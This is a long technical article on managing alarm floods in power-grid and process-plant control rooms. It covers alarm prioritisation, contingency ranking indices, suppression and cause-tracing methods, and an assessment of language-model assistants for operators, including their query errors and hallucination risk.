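Engineers can use delays for signals that are either on or off, such as the loss of a data link, where deadbands do not work. An off-delay keeps the alarm active until the condition has been absent for a set time, so a flickering signal produces one long alarm. An on-delay holds the alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time, so brief flickers raise no alarm. OG&E plans a slight delay of this kind for the voltage regulators that filled its log.

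An on-delay uses up warning time. Suppose an alarm starts at 100 and damage begins at 110. If the value rises by 2 a minute, the operator has five minutes' warning, and a 30-second delay reduces that to four and a half. If the value rises by 10 a minute, the operator has one minute, and the same delay cuts that to 30 seconds. Engineers should set the delay by the fastest rise they expect the operator to handle. If the time left is too short for a person to respond however well the alarm is tuned, the response has to be automatic.

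Repeated alarms can also be a symptom of faulty hardware. A deadband or delay will reduce the alarms from a failing sensor without repairing it, so maintenance staff also need to know about the fault.

### What clean-up programmes have achieved

The two grid companies tested their changes on old logs. FirstEnergy examined the effect of leaving out return-to-normal messages, the most frequent alarms and repeating alarms. Hemmati and colleagues re-sorted OG&E's recloser messages from the first five months of 2023 and found that the change would have moved 60 to 99 per cent of them out of the main alarm window, depending on the month and the type of recloser. These tests show how many messages a new rule would remove, but not whether operators would then respond better.

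Combined Cycle Journal's *Best Practices* reports that a gas-fired power station in Massachusetts had about 133,000 alarms in just over three months of 2013, and that the ten most frequent accounted for 40.8 per cent of them. Staff there similarly calculated that removing duplicates and other nuisance alarms would cut the average from 10.4 to 3.1 per ten minutes, still about three times the target.

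Process plants have reported results from live operation. Reising and Montgomery collected accounts from several unnamed sites, and the Canadian and Kuwaiti refineries published their own.

| Site | What staff did | Change in alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Site B | One review of the worst offenders | Down by nearly 40% |
| Site C | Six months of monitoring and fixing the worst offenders | Down by about 75% |
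| Site D | A full review, then more than two years of monthly work on the worst offenders | Down by about 94% |
| Irving Oil, two units | A full review | Down by 45% |
| Kuwaiti refinery, one subsystem | A full review | Down by a factor of more than 30 |

These are success stories without comparison groups, so they show what is possible better than what is typical. The Kuwaiti result needs particular caution because the refinery had just finished commissioning 33 new units, and some of the early alarms might have subsided without a review. Site D's record is more persuasive because the alarm rate kept falling for years while the site added equipment. Its first review increased the number of configured alarms by nearly 20 per cent, yet a third fewer sounded, so the number configured is a poor guide to the operator's load.

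Reising and Montgomery also compared 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and chemical plants. Average alarm rates were lower where staff had reviewed more of the signals and where they checked more often for the alarms that sounded most. But rates were higher where staff monitored the average rate more often, perhaps because staff watch the rate more when it is high. The statistical model explained only about half the variation between consoles.

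Reducing the number of alarms also makes it harder for operators to notice when the alarm system has failed, so an automatic test of the system becomes more important. Control Design's *DTE Energy Tackles Unruly Alarms* reports that operators at a DTE Energy power station in Michigan had judged a unit's condition by the volume of alarms. At FirstEnergy's later average of 786 alarms a day, half an hour without an alarm would strongly suggest a fault in the alarm system. If alarms arrived at random at an average of one per ten minutes, about one half-hour in twenty would have none by chance.

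### Why floods remain

Lowering the average alarm rate has often done little to reduce the alarm load in emergencies. About a third of the 37 consoles that Reising and Montgomery studied met the target of less than one alarm per ten minutes on average, but only two came close to EEMUA 191's target of no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset. Twenty-four consoles had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The two best consoles may have had no serious upset during data collection. The sample probably also made the industry look better than it was, since well-run consoles were more likely to have data to contribute.

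Site C still had floods after major upsets despite its 75 per cent reduction. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* (2015), a conference paper, similarly reports that reviews with fixed alarm settings typically improve average alarm rates, but that a large majority of plants see no real improvement in floods.

Different alarms dominate at different times. Suppose a control room logs 10,000 alarms in a month. Ten faulty signals produce 9,000 of them, and one major fault sets off a flood of 300, each on a different device. Repairing the ten signals cuts the monthly total by 90 per cent but removes at most ten alarms from the flood.

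Turning unnecessary alarms into events reduces floods more, because those messages also disappear in an emergency. In the three-line example, it would reduce eight messages to one or two. But many alarms that need a response in normal running need none after a major fault. Low flow from a pump needs attention while the plant is running, but after the whole plant has shut down, it is expected at every pump and requires no action. A review that gives each alarm one fixed setting cannot cover both situations, so the alarm system also needs rules that change with the state of the plant.

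## Ranking alarms by the danger they signal

Even after a thorough review of the alarms, a major fault can leave an operator with dozens that each need a response. Priorities help the operator choose which to handle first. Most control rooms assign each alarm's priority in advance. This works for everyday faults but can fail badly in a cascade, when the danger an alarm signals depends on what has already failed.

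### Consequence and time

EEMUA's *Alarm Priority* defines priority as the ranking of alarms by severity and response time. Review teams usually read it off a grid, which NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), guidance from the US medical research agency, describes as the most frequent method. One side of the grid gives the consequence if nobody acts, and the other gives the time available to act. A small grid for a power company might look like this:

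| Consequence if nobody acts | Over 30 minutes to act | 10 to 30 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few customers lose power briefly | Low | Low | Medium |
| A town loses power, or equipment is damaged | Low | Medium | High |
| A city loses power, or someone could die | Medium | High | High |

EPRI's *Distributed Control System Alarm Prioritization and Standardization Guide* (2018) lists the alarms that review teams ranked highest at several types of power station. At gas-fired stations that also have a steam turbine, a low water level in the high-pressure boiler drum is a second-priority alarm, and a very low level is a first-priority alarm. Both alarms concern the same problem, but the operator has less time left to respond when the very-low-level alarm sounds.

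The usual target is for about 5 per cent of alarms to be high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. In a flood of sixty alarms, three would then be high priority, and an operator who spent a minute on each could get through them in three minutes. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) reports that 87 per cent of the alarms at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994 were high priority. At that share, 52 of the sixty alarms would be high priority, and the operator would need 52 minutes.

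Milford Haven was an extreme case of a common tendency to rate too many alarms high priority. In a university thesis, Hills compared a company's alarms with the industry standards and found that the share of alarms rated high priority averaged five to six times the limit. A team that reviews alarms one at a time has a reason to rate each one high, since nobody wants to have given a low priority to the alarm that preceded an accident. But each extra high-priority alarm makes the others harder to pick out.

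Engineers disagree about whether the 5 per cent target for high-priority alarms applies to the alarms in the configuration or to those that actually sound. *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, by the safety consultancy exida, points out that the standards set it for the alarms that sound. Suppose a plant has 1,000 alarms, of which 50 are high priority, and each of those 50 sounds ten times as often as each of the others. The configuration meets the target, but about a third of the alarms the operator receives are high priority.

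exida also describes practitioners who give every alarm a numerical score, assign high priority to the top 5 per cent, and accept whatever mix then sounds. This guarantees the configured share, but it makes an alarm's priority depend on how many other alarms the plant has. If 200 of the 1,000 alarms warned of a possible death, 150 of them would lose their high priority. The target is more useful as a check on the review than as a quota. A control room should also expect to exceed it during a major fault, when more of the alarms really are serious.

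### The same trip in three situations

Suppose an alarm signals that one of the three identical lines supplying the city in the earlier example has tripped. Each line has a limit of 140 MW. The danger depends on how much power the city is drawing and whether another line is already out.

| City's demand | Lines already out | Flow on each surviving line | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | None | 60 MW | Minor: if another line failed, the last could carry all 120 MW |
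| 200 MW | None | 100 MW | Serious: if another line failed, the last would have to carry 200 MW |
| 200 MW | One | 200 MW | Critical: the last line is far over its limit and about to trip |

A fixed priority can suit only one of these rows. If the review team chooses high, the operator will receive a high-priority alarm on many quiet nights when there is little to do, but with a low priority the alarm may be far down the list when the city is about to lose power.

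One remedy is state-based alarming, which NIH describes as software detecting whether equipment is running, starting up or tripped and changing its alarm levels and priorities to match. This suits a plant with a handful of operating states, because engineers can choose the priorities for each state in advance. A large grid has too many possible combinations of failures for that. With 1,000 lines, there are 499,500 possible pairs of failed lines and about 166 million sets of three.

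A grid's control room therefore has to calculate priorities from the current state of the grid, using the state estimator and contingency analysis. The alarm system matches their results to the active alarms and raises the priority of any alarm whose equipment is now overloaded or has lost its backup. It repeats the calculation whenever equipment trips or reconnects. In the example, the line-trip alarm would rise from minor to critical automatically.

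The drawback is that the list keeps changing order while the operator is reading it. Designers can reduce this by letting an alarm rise at once but fall only after the danger has stayed lower for several minutes. A short reason beside the alarm, such as "last line to the city", would help the operator understand why it moved. If the analysis stops or its data are too old, the alarm system should return to the fixed priorities and clearly show the change.

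### Spare time

The grid uses the time available to act, but some responses take much longer than others. Spare time is the time until harm minus the time needed to respond, which includes both the operator's work and the wait for the equipment to take effect.

Suppose four alarms arrive within a few seconds. The table lists them by fixed priority, with the newer of the two medium alarms first.

| Alarm | Fixed priority | What happens if nobody acts | Time until harm | Time to respond | Spare time | New rank |
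|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot transformer | High | A second transformer takes over | 60 min | 10 min | 50 min | 4 |
| Low voltage at a factory | Medium | The factory loses 20 MW | 18 min | 5 min | 13 min | 3 |
| Overloaded line | Medium | The city loses 200 MW | 12 min | 8 min | 4 min | 1 |
| Low generation reserve | Low | Operators have to shed 100 MW | 40 min | 35 min | 5 min | 2 |

An operator who follows the fixed priorities works on the transformer for ten minutes and then turns to the factory. The city loses power in the twelfth minute. The operator also starts the reserve generator too late. The new ranking puts the line first because it has the worst consequence and the least spare time. The low reserve moves from last place to second, although its deadline is 40 minutes away, because the generator takes so long to start.

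Even with the new order, if the operator spends eight minutes on the line before starting the generator, the generator will be ready after 43 minutes, three minutes late. But if starting it takes a two-minute telephone call followed by 33 minutes of warming up, the operator can make the call first, finish with the line after ten minutes and the factory after 15, and still have plenty of time for the transformer. A display should therefore show the time the operator must work separately from the time the equipment needs to get ready. When a small problem is more urgent than a large one, the operator can deal with the small one first as long as the work fits within the large one's spare time.

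If the spare time is negative, moving the alarm to the top of the list will not help. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Alarm Management Guidance* (2014) gives a rule of thumb that an operator usually needs at least five minutes to recognise an abnormal condition and act. Engineers should consider an automatic response if conditions can go from normal to abnormal in less than five minutes, and require one if this can happen in less than two. Once it is too late to prevent the harm, the operator's time is better spent on limiting the consequences.

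The time until harm is often uncertain. If a line is carrying 130 MW and its flow is rising by 1 MW a minute, it will reach its 140 MW limit in ten minutes, but the failure of another line could push it over the limit immediately. For a failure that has not happened yet, operators should compare the response time with how long the surviving equipment would last afterwards. In the 2011 blackout, gas turbines that needed ten minutes to respond were supposed to relieve a transformer that lasted four. They would have been six minutes too late unless operators had started them before anything failed.

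Software can take the deadline into account when it decides who should act. *ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) describes such a planner for aircraft. It ranks the underlying hazards, such as bad weather or a wrong altitude, instead of the separate alerts they cause. In one simulation with two hazards, the planner gave both to the pilot while there was plenty of time, then passed the less severe one to the automatic system as the deadline approached. It turned to automation earlier during landing because its model treated the pilot as slower then. Calculating a plan for an example with a 20-second deadline took 40.5 seconds, so Carlin and colleagues intended to calculate plans in advance and look them up in flight. A control room could do the same, but it would have stored plans only for combinations of failures its staff had foreseen.

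### Scoring possible failures

Contingency analysis can produce thousands of results, one for each possible failure, and the control room has to rank those too. A common method gives each failure a single score, called a performance index:

PI = sum over all lines of (flow / limit)^(2n)

For each possible failure, the program works out how much each line would carry afterward, divides that by the line's limit, and raises the result to the power 2n, where n is a whole number that engineers choose. It then adds up the results for all the lines and puts the failure with the highest total at the top of the list.

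The sum can hide an overload, a problem known as masking. Suppose that after failure A, ten lines would each carry 0.8 of their limit. After failure B, one line would carry 1.3 times its limit and the other nine would carry 0.5 of theirs. Failure B is worse because it overloads a line, but with n = 1 it scores 1.3² + 9 × 0.5² = 3.94, while A scores 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 and ranks higher.

| n | Score for A (no overload) | Score for B (one overload) | Ranked higher |
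|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 3.94 | A |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.4 | A |
| 3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | B |
| 4 | 1.7 | 8.2 | B |

A higher power shrinks the contribution of lines below their limits and magnifies that of lines above them. But a value of n that works on a small grid may fail on a larger one. With 100 lines instead of ten, A has 100 lines at 0.8, and B has one at 1.3 and 99 at 0.5. At n = 4, A scores 16.8 and B only 8.5, so the overload in B is masked again. At n = 5, B scores higher again.

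Raising n much further causes a different problem, because the worst line dominates the score. At n = 4, two lines at 1.25 times their limits together score higher than one line at 1.3 times its limit, but at n = 10 the single line scores higher. The right order depends on what would happen next, which the formula doesn't take into account.

Another approach is to count only the overloads. The index in *Graph Computing based Fast Screening in Contingency Analysis* (2019) adds up the squares of the amounts by which flows and voltages exceed their limits, with penalties for lost generation, lost customers, a grid that splits into pieces, and cases that the calculation cannot solve. Failure A would score zero and B more than zero, however many lightly loaded lines the grid has. But ten lines at 0.99 of their limits would also score zero, so operators need a separate warning for small margins.

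*Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) combines the number of limit violations with their total, maximum and average size. Suppose one failure would put a single line 30 per cent over its limit, and another would put three lines 12 per cent over each. The second failure is worse by number and total (36 against 30), but the first is worse by maximum and average, so the ranking depends on the weight engineers give each measure. If protection trips a line at 25 per cent over its limit, they should give the maximum a large weight, because the single line would trip straight away while the other three might leave time to act.

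Researchers have understood for decades that choosing an index means judging danger. *The application of decision theory to contingency selection* (1982) treats an index as a rule for deciding which failures would break a limit, and gives a method for setting its weights. *An advanced contingency selection algorithm*, by Mikolinnas and Wollenberg, addresses calculation errors that had caused an earlier algorithm to misrank some cases. Their algorithm produced nearly the same ranking as running a simplified power-flow calculation on every case, in a fraction of the time. An accurate calculation can still rank the wrong failure first if the index is badly chosen.

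### Learned rankings

Fully calculating the effects of every possible failure can take too long on a large grid, especially when cases with several simultaneous failures are included. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict how severe each case would be. Salako, Osikomaiya and Olamiju (2026), in *Data-Optimized Contingency Screening*, simulated up to three simultaneous failures on two small test grids, with 14 and 30 junctions. They labelled each case safe, moderate or severe and trained three standard types of model to predict the label from voltages, flows and generator output.

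Severe cases were rare, making up only 14 of the 3,136 cases in the smaller grid's data. A model that labelled every case safe would have been right 97 per cent of the time but missed every severe one. Salako and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of severe cases that a model identified. Their best model, a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, had a recall of 0.95 on the larger grid and 0.75 on the smaller one. Another type of model identified none of the severe cases on the smaller grid until the researchers reduced the number of inputs. Adding artificial severe cases to the training data cut the random forest's recall on the smaller grid to 0.5.

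The results for the smaller grid are weak evidence either way. Every recall figure there is a multiple of a quarter, which suggests that the test included only four severe cases. The recall of 0.95 is more reliable, but it still means the model missed one severe case in twenty.

The labels are also a problem. They came from a performance index that added a score for line flows to a similar one for voltages, and Salako and colleagues give n = 1 as the default, the value at which the real overload ranked below the harmless case in the example above. If they used the default, the labels could have been distorted by masking, and high recall would show only that the model reproduced the index. The test cases also came from the same simulations as the training cases, so the results do not show how the model would perform if the grid changed in a way the simulations did not cover.

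A learned model would be safer if it only chose the order in which the full calculations run. A severe case that the model underrated would then appear later in the results, whereas the operator might never see it if the model's ranking replaced the calculations.

### What the scores miss

Every score depends on the computer's model of the grid, and a better index would not correct an error in that model. Suppose the city in the earlier example draws 200 MW and one of its three lines is out, but the model still shows it in service. The computer predicts that if another line fails, two lines will carry 100 MW each, but actually the last line would carry all 200 MW. With n = 4, the failure should score about 17, but the computer gives it 0.14, which would put it near the bottom of the list.

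Missing or old measurements can have the same effect. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that grid companies need criteria for spotting bad data, such as values that are outside a plausible range, not updated in time, or entered by hand. The companies must also show operators the quality of the data and of the analysis. A ranked list should likewise show the age of the data behind each score.

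Sometimes the calculation produces no answer. In January 2025, icing from a winter storm in Texas put about thirty lines out of service, on top of planned outages. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in most of the state, reports that this left some contingencies unsolved. The grid operator declared a transmission emergency until staff could work out which lines to switch. A contingency may go unsolved because of a numerical fault, or because the grid has no stable state after that failure. It belongs near the top of the list until someone has checked it, but it could end up at the bottom if the program leaves its score blank.

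Rankings of single failures are also a poor guide to which pairs are dangerous. Thacker (2026), in *Minimum Bounding Sets for N-1-1 Branch Contingencies Under Thermal and Voltage Limits*, gives an example with three lines, labelled K, J and M here. J initially carries no power, so losing it alone has no effect. Losing K alone sends its power through J and leaves the flow on M unchanged. But if both fail, the power has to go through M, where the flow rises from 1.7 to 30 MW. A ranking based on how each single failure affects M would put K and J last.

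Thacker used public test grids to test a rule that pairs up the ten worst single failures for each line. The rule missed the worst pair for 6 of 78 violated limits on one grid, 51 of 657 on another and 40 of 120 on a third. One of the worst pairs included a line that ranked 1,428th out of 1,429 as a single failure.

Fast formulas for pairs of failures do better but still make mistakes. *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization* (2026) compared quick estimates with full power-flow calculations and found a rank correlation of 0.99 for single failures but 0.83 for pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order. The estimates identified all of the most critical single failures and 83 per cent of the highest-ranked pairs.

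Thacker's own method searches for the worst pair for each limit and stops only when it can prove that no remaining pair is worse. On a test grid with 2,869 junctions and about 7.2 million possible pairs, it found in 64 seconds that 893 pairs were enough to cover the worst case for all 1,616 violated limits. That is fast enough for a control room to repeat within the half-hour allowed for an assessment. But the proof holds only for a simplified model of the grid, and such models tend to understate the most extreme cases, including grid collapse.

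Rerunning the single-failure analysis after each trip would also reveal the danger in the three-line example. Once K has failed, J carries K's power, and the analysis shows that losing J would be serious. This helps only if operators have time to act between the two failures. In 2011, two transformers tripped within 40 seconds of the first failure, so the operators would have needed to know about the combination beforehand.

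Line loading is also a poor guide to some kinds of trouble. Voltage can rise too high when lines are lightly loaded, and the index would then be low. Adding a voltage score helps, but both scores describe a steady state and can miss oscillations. A line whose flow swings between 50 and 90 MW averages 70 MW, which looks harmless against a limit of 140 MW. Texas RE recorded 24 oscillation events in 2025 at equipment that connects to the grid through power electronics, such as solar farms and batteries. These events tended to affect a single site and had no wide effect, but they still need their own alarms, based on measurements fast enough to show the swings.

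### Where to rank a monitoring failure

The main argument for ranking the loss of monitoring near the top is that no other alarm can reach the operator if the alarm program fails. Nobody can calculate the spare time for a danger that nobody can see, and the 2003 blackout showed how long operators can mistake a lack of alarms for safety. Such failures are fairly common. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 231 reportable failures of more than 30 minutes between 2020 and 2024 in energy management systems, the computers that grid companies use to monitor and control their networks. That is nearly one a week in the area NERC covers, and software was the main cause.

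The argument against giving monitoring faults a high priority is that operators can seldom repair them. EPRI describes a separate "diagnostic" priority for failed sensors, because operators can only ask maintenance staff to fix them. LANL goes further and advises against creating an alarm if the only response is to call someone. A large plant has thousands of sensors, and a storm or a failed data link can disable many of them at once. If every failure had a high priority, the resulting alarms would bury those about the plant itself.

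But EPRI's highest-priority alarms for gas-fired stations include one for disagreement between the instruments that measure the water level in the boiler drum. This monitoring fault ranks alongside a dangerously low water level, presumably because the operator can no longer tell whether the level is safe. The priority of a monitoring fault should therefore depend on what the operator can no longer see. A failed sensor can wait for maintenance if several others still agree, but the loss of the only working sensor on the last line to a city is much more important. The priority of a fault in that sensor should therefore rise when the other lines fail.

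The loss of the whole alarm program, the state estimator or contingency analysis should rank near the top even on a quiet day. The operator can respond by searching the displays by hand, asking neighbouring control rooms to watch the area, postponing planned switching, and running the grid with a larger margin. An alarm about immediate danger to life, or a line that will trip within minutes, should still come first.

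This warning also needs its own route to the operator, since a failed alarm program cannot display it. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires grid companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. In its explanation of the rule, NERC specifies that the monitor and the processor must not fail together. The regular test alarm described earlier, with its separate sounding device, would meet both requirements.

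## Grouping, suppressing and summarising alarms during a flood

Ranking puts the alarms of a flood in order but leaves all of them on the list. Many report the same fault from different places, and others report its expected consequences. Software can hide the expected alarms, group those with a common cause, or summarise the whole flood in a few sentences. Methods that clear more of the screen also do more harm when their explanation of the flood is wrong.

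### Hiding what the plant's state explains

The simplest method is to suppress alarms by operating state. For example, engineers write a rule that hides a pump's low-flow alarm while the pump is stopped. The computer checks the pump's state whenever the alarm would sound, and if the pump is stopped, it logs the alarm without showing it. When the pump restarts, the computer waits perhaps 20 seconds for the flow to build up and then stops hiding the alarm. A rule for a whole plant works the same way, with a state such as "reactor shut down" and a long list of alarms that are normal in that state.

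A rule that hides the low-flow alarm when a pump is stopped has to use the pump's real state, not the computer's order. If the computer orders the pump to stop but a switch sticks, the pump could keep running against a closed valve and overheat while the rule hides the alarm. A valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in the same way, because it showed the order to close the valve rather than the valve's position. The current in the pump's motor is better evidence that the pump has stopped. The rule must also leave one alarm in place for a pump that stops without being ordered to.

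Without such rules, operators may hide alarms by hand. The accelerator operators interviewed for the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* had to remember which alarms they had bypassed, and some kept personal lists. One operator forgot a bypassed alarm and remembered it only after noticing a problem with the system. The guide recommends that the control system keep track of special alarm conditions instead.

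After a trip, the most important message may be about an expected action that didn't happen. If 30 valves should close and 29 do, hiding the 29 expected messages helps only if another rule raises an alarm for the valve still open after, say, ten seconds.

Grids have too many possible states for engineers to write a rule for each, but some simple rules still work. For example, when a data link fails, the system can replace the separate messages about every device that reports through it with one alarm, such as "contact lost with substation, 40 devices not monitored". The alarm includes the number of devices because any of them could now fail without the operator knowing.

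### Capturing the first alarm

A compressor may trip because of low oil pressure, high vibration or high temperature. Once it has stopped, the oil pressure falls anyway, so the alarm list no longer shows which problem came first. First-alarm capture marks the earliest alarm in such a group and keeps the mark until an operator resets it.

Putting alarms in the right order depends on accurate times. CSIRO's *EPRI Control Room of the Future Stage 3 Final Report* describes work on alarms from the Australian Energy Market Operator, whose records are accurate to one second. Protection can trip several lines within a second, and their alarms would then all carry the same time. The delays that engineers add to stop alarms flickering can also reverse the order. If the alarm for the cause has a 30-second delay and the alarm for its effect has a five-second delay, the effect may appear first.

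The first alarm may also come from somewhere other than the fault. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) tested several methods on simulated floods in a telephone and data network, where the true cause of each flood was known. A rule that took the earliest critical alarm as the cause was right 65 per cent of the time. But it failed in all 12 cases where a site had lost power, because such a site sends no alarms. Two other methods traced connections from the devices that raised alarms, and treated a site as a possible cause if everything there had gone quiet at once. One found the site without power in all 12 cases and the other in ten.

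### Following a map of cause and effect

Tracing connections in this way requires a map, which for a process plant can be a signed directed graph. *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022) lists this type of graph among the methods for filtering alarm floods. Each point on the graph is a measurement or a piece of equipment. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, with a plus sign if the two rise and fall together and a minus sign if one rises as the other falls. For each possible cause, the computer follows the arrows to predict which alarms it would produce, then compares them with the alarms that have arrived.

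Suppose ten alarms arrive within about a minute at a refinery unit. One of the possible causes is the failure of cooling pump A.

| Seconds | Alarm | Would the failure of pump A explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooling pump A stopped | Yes |
| 2 | Low cooling-water pressure | Yes |
| 3 | Low cooling-water flow | Yes |
| 25 | Condenser outlet too hot | Yes, it has lost its cooling |
| 32 | Compressor oil too hot | Yes, it has lost its cooling |
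| 40 | Low level in the cooling-water tank | No, the level should hold steady or rise |
| 48 | High pressure in the column | Yes, vapour is no longer condensing |
| 55 | Gas detected at the loading bay | No, the map shows no connection |
| 60 | Relief valve open | Yes, it is relieving the column |
| 62 | High flow to the flare | Yes, from the relief valve |

The computer then compares this cause with others on the map.

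| Possible cause | Alarms explained | Expected alarms that have not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A failed | 8 | 0 |
| The pump house lost power | 8 | 2 (fans and water treatment stopped) |
| The condenser is blocked | 4 | 0 |

The failure of pump A fits best, but the two missing alarms are only weak evidence against a power failure, which could also have stopped the sensors from sending them. The display can now show three lines instead of ten: "pump A probably failed (8 alarms)", the low tank level and the gas.

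The two misfits must stay visible because either could matter more than the other eight alarms. The low tank level suggests that water is leaving the system, perhaps through a burst pipe that also made pump A trip. If so, starting the standby pump, which is the usual response to a pump failure, would push the remaining water out through the break. The gas at the loading bay may be a separate emergency. A filter that grouped alarms only because they arrived in the same minute would have hidden both warnings under the pump failure. The alarm about water beneath the reactor building at Three Mile Island was a similar misfit.

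Some of the other eight alarms may still need a response after they are grouped. The operator may have to cut the heat to the column well before anyone repairs the pump. The line about pump A should therefore also show the most urgent consequence and the time left to deal with it.

Drawing the map takes a lot of work, and software can do only part of it. *LMT* (2026) used a language model to help work out causes from the text of 97 alarms that a factory machine produced in a week. The wording gave strong clues but was rarely enough to show which of two related alarms had influenced the other. A grid company has an advantage because it already keeps a model of how its lines connect.

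### Matching a flood to earlier ones

A control room can also search its past alarm logs for a similar flood. Sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare DNA, lines up two lists of alarms in order and leaves a gap wherever one list has an alarm that the other lacks. Suppose each match adds two points and each gap subtracts one. The new flood below includes the gas alarm but lacks the flow alarm because a sensor has failed.

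| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pump failure | Pump | Pressure | Flow | Condenser | (gap) | Column |
| New flood | Pump | Pressure | (gap) | Condenser | Gas | Column |
| Points | +2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |

The total is 6, and an identical flood would have scored 10. An earlier flood from a blocked condenser, with alarms for the condenser, the column and the relief valve, would score 0 against the new one. The computer would therefore show the operator the pump failure and how the crew responded. Alarms that arrive within a second or two of each other can easily swap places, so a good scoring rule should not penalise such swaps.

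Other programs use statistics to recognise a flood. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021) treats the fault as a hidden cause that makes certain alarm sequences more likely. On 42 test sequences, the program took less than a second to identify the fault, with at least 90 per cent accuracy after more than three alarms. It was less reliable after only the first few alarms, when an operator would have the most time to use the answer.

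Results from a real control room are harder to interpret. A project reported by CSIRO used 8.8 million alarm records from two months at the Australian Energy Market Operator. Operators helped label the alarms from incidents, and a neural network learned to pick out such alarms and link each one to a similar past incident. The network was about 93 per cent accurate, but the test had only 82 alarms, 16 of them from incidents. A program that labelled every alarm "no incident" would have scored 80 per cent. The network made about six mistakes, and if all six were missed incident alarms, it found only ten of the 16.

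The project also showed that a close match can mislead. A circuit breaker produces the same alarm whether it opens for planned maintenance or because of a fault, so the researchers added the schedule of planned outages to distinguish the two. One serious incident, on 8 June 2023, caused no great rise in the number of alarms, so software that starts analysing alarms only once a flood begins would have missed it.

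### Three assistants built on language models

Language models can let operators ask about an alarm flood in ordinary words. Research institutes have developed three such tools for grid control rooms, all of them advisory.

According to Singhvi's *Control Center of the Future* (2025), an operator using EPRI's aLLarMa types a question, which the model turns into a query for a database that stores alarms together with the network's connections. The model then rewrites the database's answer as readable text. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies has an alarm tool called SEA-IT as part of its eGridGPT project. In an example from Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, SEA-IT reports that many lines are down and measurements have stopped, asks whether to restart the data link, and then offers a new power-flow calculation and a change in generation. GridCompanion, built by the German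 research organisation Fraunhofer, can respond to a fault message by searching for possible causes and simulating possible responses without anyone asking, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *GridCompanion* (2025).

| | aLLarMa | SEA-IT | GridCompanion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it reads | Alarm archive and network model | Alarm database and operating instructions | Data from control, equipment and log systems; manuals and company rules |
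| What computes the answer | The database, from a query the model writes | Simulations and other tools that the model calls, with the model writing the advice | Conventional analysis programs that the model selects |
| Can it act? | No, it answers questions and suggests basic actions | It asks the operator to answer yes or no | No, its connection is read-only |
| What its developers have tested | Retrieving and modifying data | For eGridGPT, matching equipment names | Trial use at three grid companies |

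None of these tests measures how much a tool helps during a flood. In *aLLarMa*, Shah, Kelly and Tang present a benchmark with separate tests for retrieving and modifying data, and they publish the logs behind its scores. A perfect retrieval score would show only that the tool finds what the operator asks for, and an operator in trouble may not know what to ask.

The only case study in *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) covered a different task, in which eGridGPT matched equipment names in the real-time computer system to those in the planning models. A simulation with the converted model closely matched one from the control room's own data. Choi and colleagues left decisions to the operator because eGridGPT could not carry out its own suggestions and was not legally accountable. SEA-IT's yes-or-no questions also formally leave decisions to the operator, but in an alarm flood like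 Milford Haven's, an operator could press "yes" with as little thought as "acknowledge".

GridCompanion has the strictest separation from the equipment. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026) reports that the system runs entirely on the grid company's own computers. Munich's city utility, one of three pilot customers, is using it first for power-flow calculations. Fraunhofer's announcements give no accuracy figures. Some of the same researchers went further in *AI Agents in Power System Operation* (Schäfer, Kummerow and colleagues, 2025), where they let a language model change a simulated grid by itself. The model consistently relieved overloaded lines.

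A language model may diagnose an alarm flood no better than a simple rule. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, a language model named the right cause in 60 per cent of 40 simulated floods, and in 62.5 per cent when it could also query a map of the network. The rule that blamed the earliest critical alarm was right in 65 per cent. These gaps amount to one or two floods, so all three methods did about equally well. The model failed every time a site had lost power, even when it could query the map, which contained the information it needed. Simpler programs that traced connections did use that information.

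### Can guardrails eliminate hallucinations?

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or unsupported as fact. EPRI (2026) states in a presentation of aLLarMa that "by-design guardrails eliminate hallucinations". Taking the facts from the database rather than from the model's training makes invented alarms less likely, but the model still writes the query and words the answer, and it can introduce errors in either step.

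Suppose an operator asks how many lines to the city are out of service. The model writes a query that counts the lines that tripped in the past hour, and the database correctly returns one. A second line has been out since yesterday for maintenance, so the right answer is two. The model invented nothing, so its answer might not count as a hallucination under a strict definition, but the operator would still believe that the city has one more line in service than it does.

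Models make mistakes when they write queries. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (2026) tested them on Cypher, a common language for querying databases of this type. On one benchmark with six sets of questions, the large models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored from 91 to 99 out of 100. A small general model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored from 62 to 75, but a model of similar size that the researchers trained for the task scored from 95 to 99. Model size matters because many control rooms cannot send data to an outside service. If 3 per cent of queries were wrong, an operator who asked 20 questions during an emergency would have a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

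Hard questions are probably riskier than that average. *Construction and Natural Language Querying of a Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph* (2026) found hand-written queries more reliable than a model's when a question involved several steps from one item to the next. Questions about a cascade often involve such steps, as in "Which substations depend on a line that is now overloaded because another line tripped?" EPRI's earlier prototype, built on made-up alarm data with a 2024 model, answered prepared questions accurately, but CSIRO warned that its answers to questions users typed freely would not be accurate.

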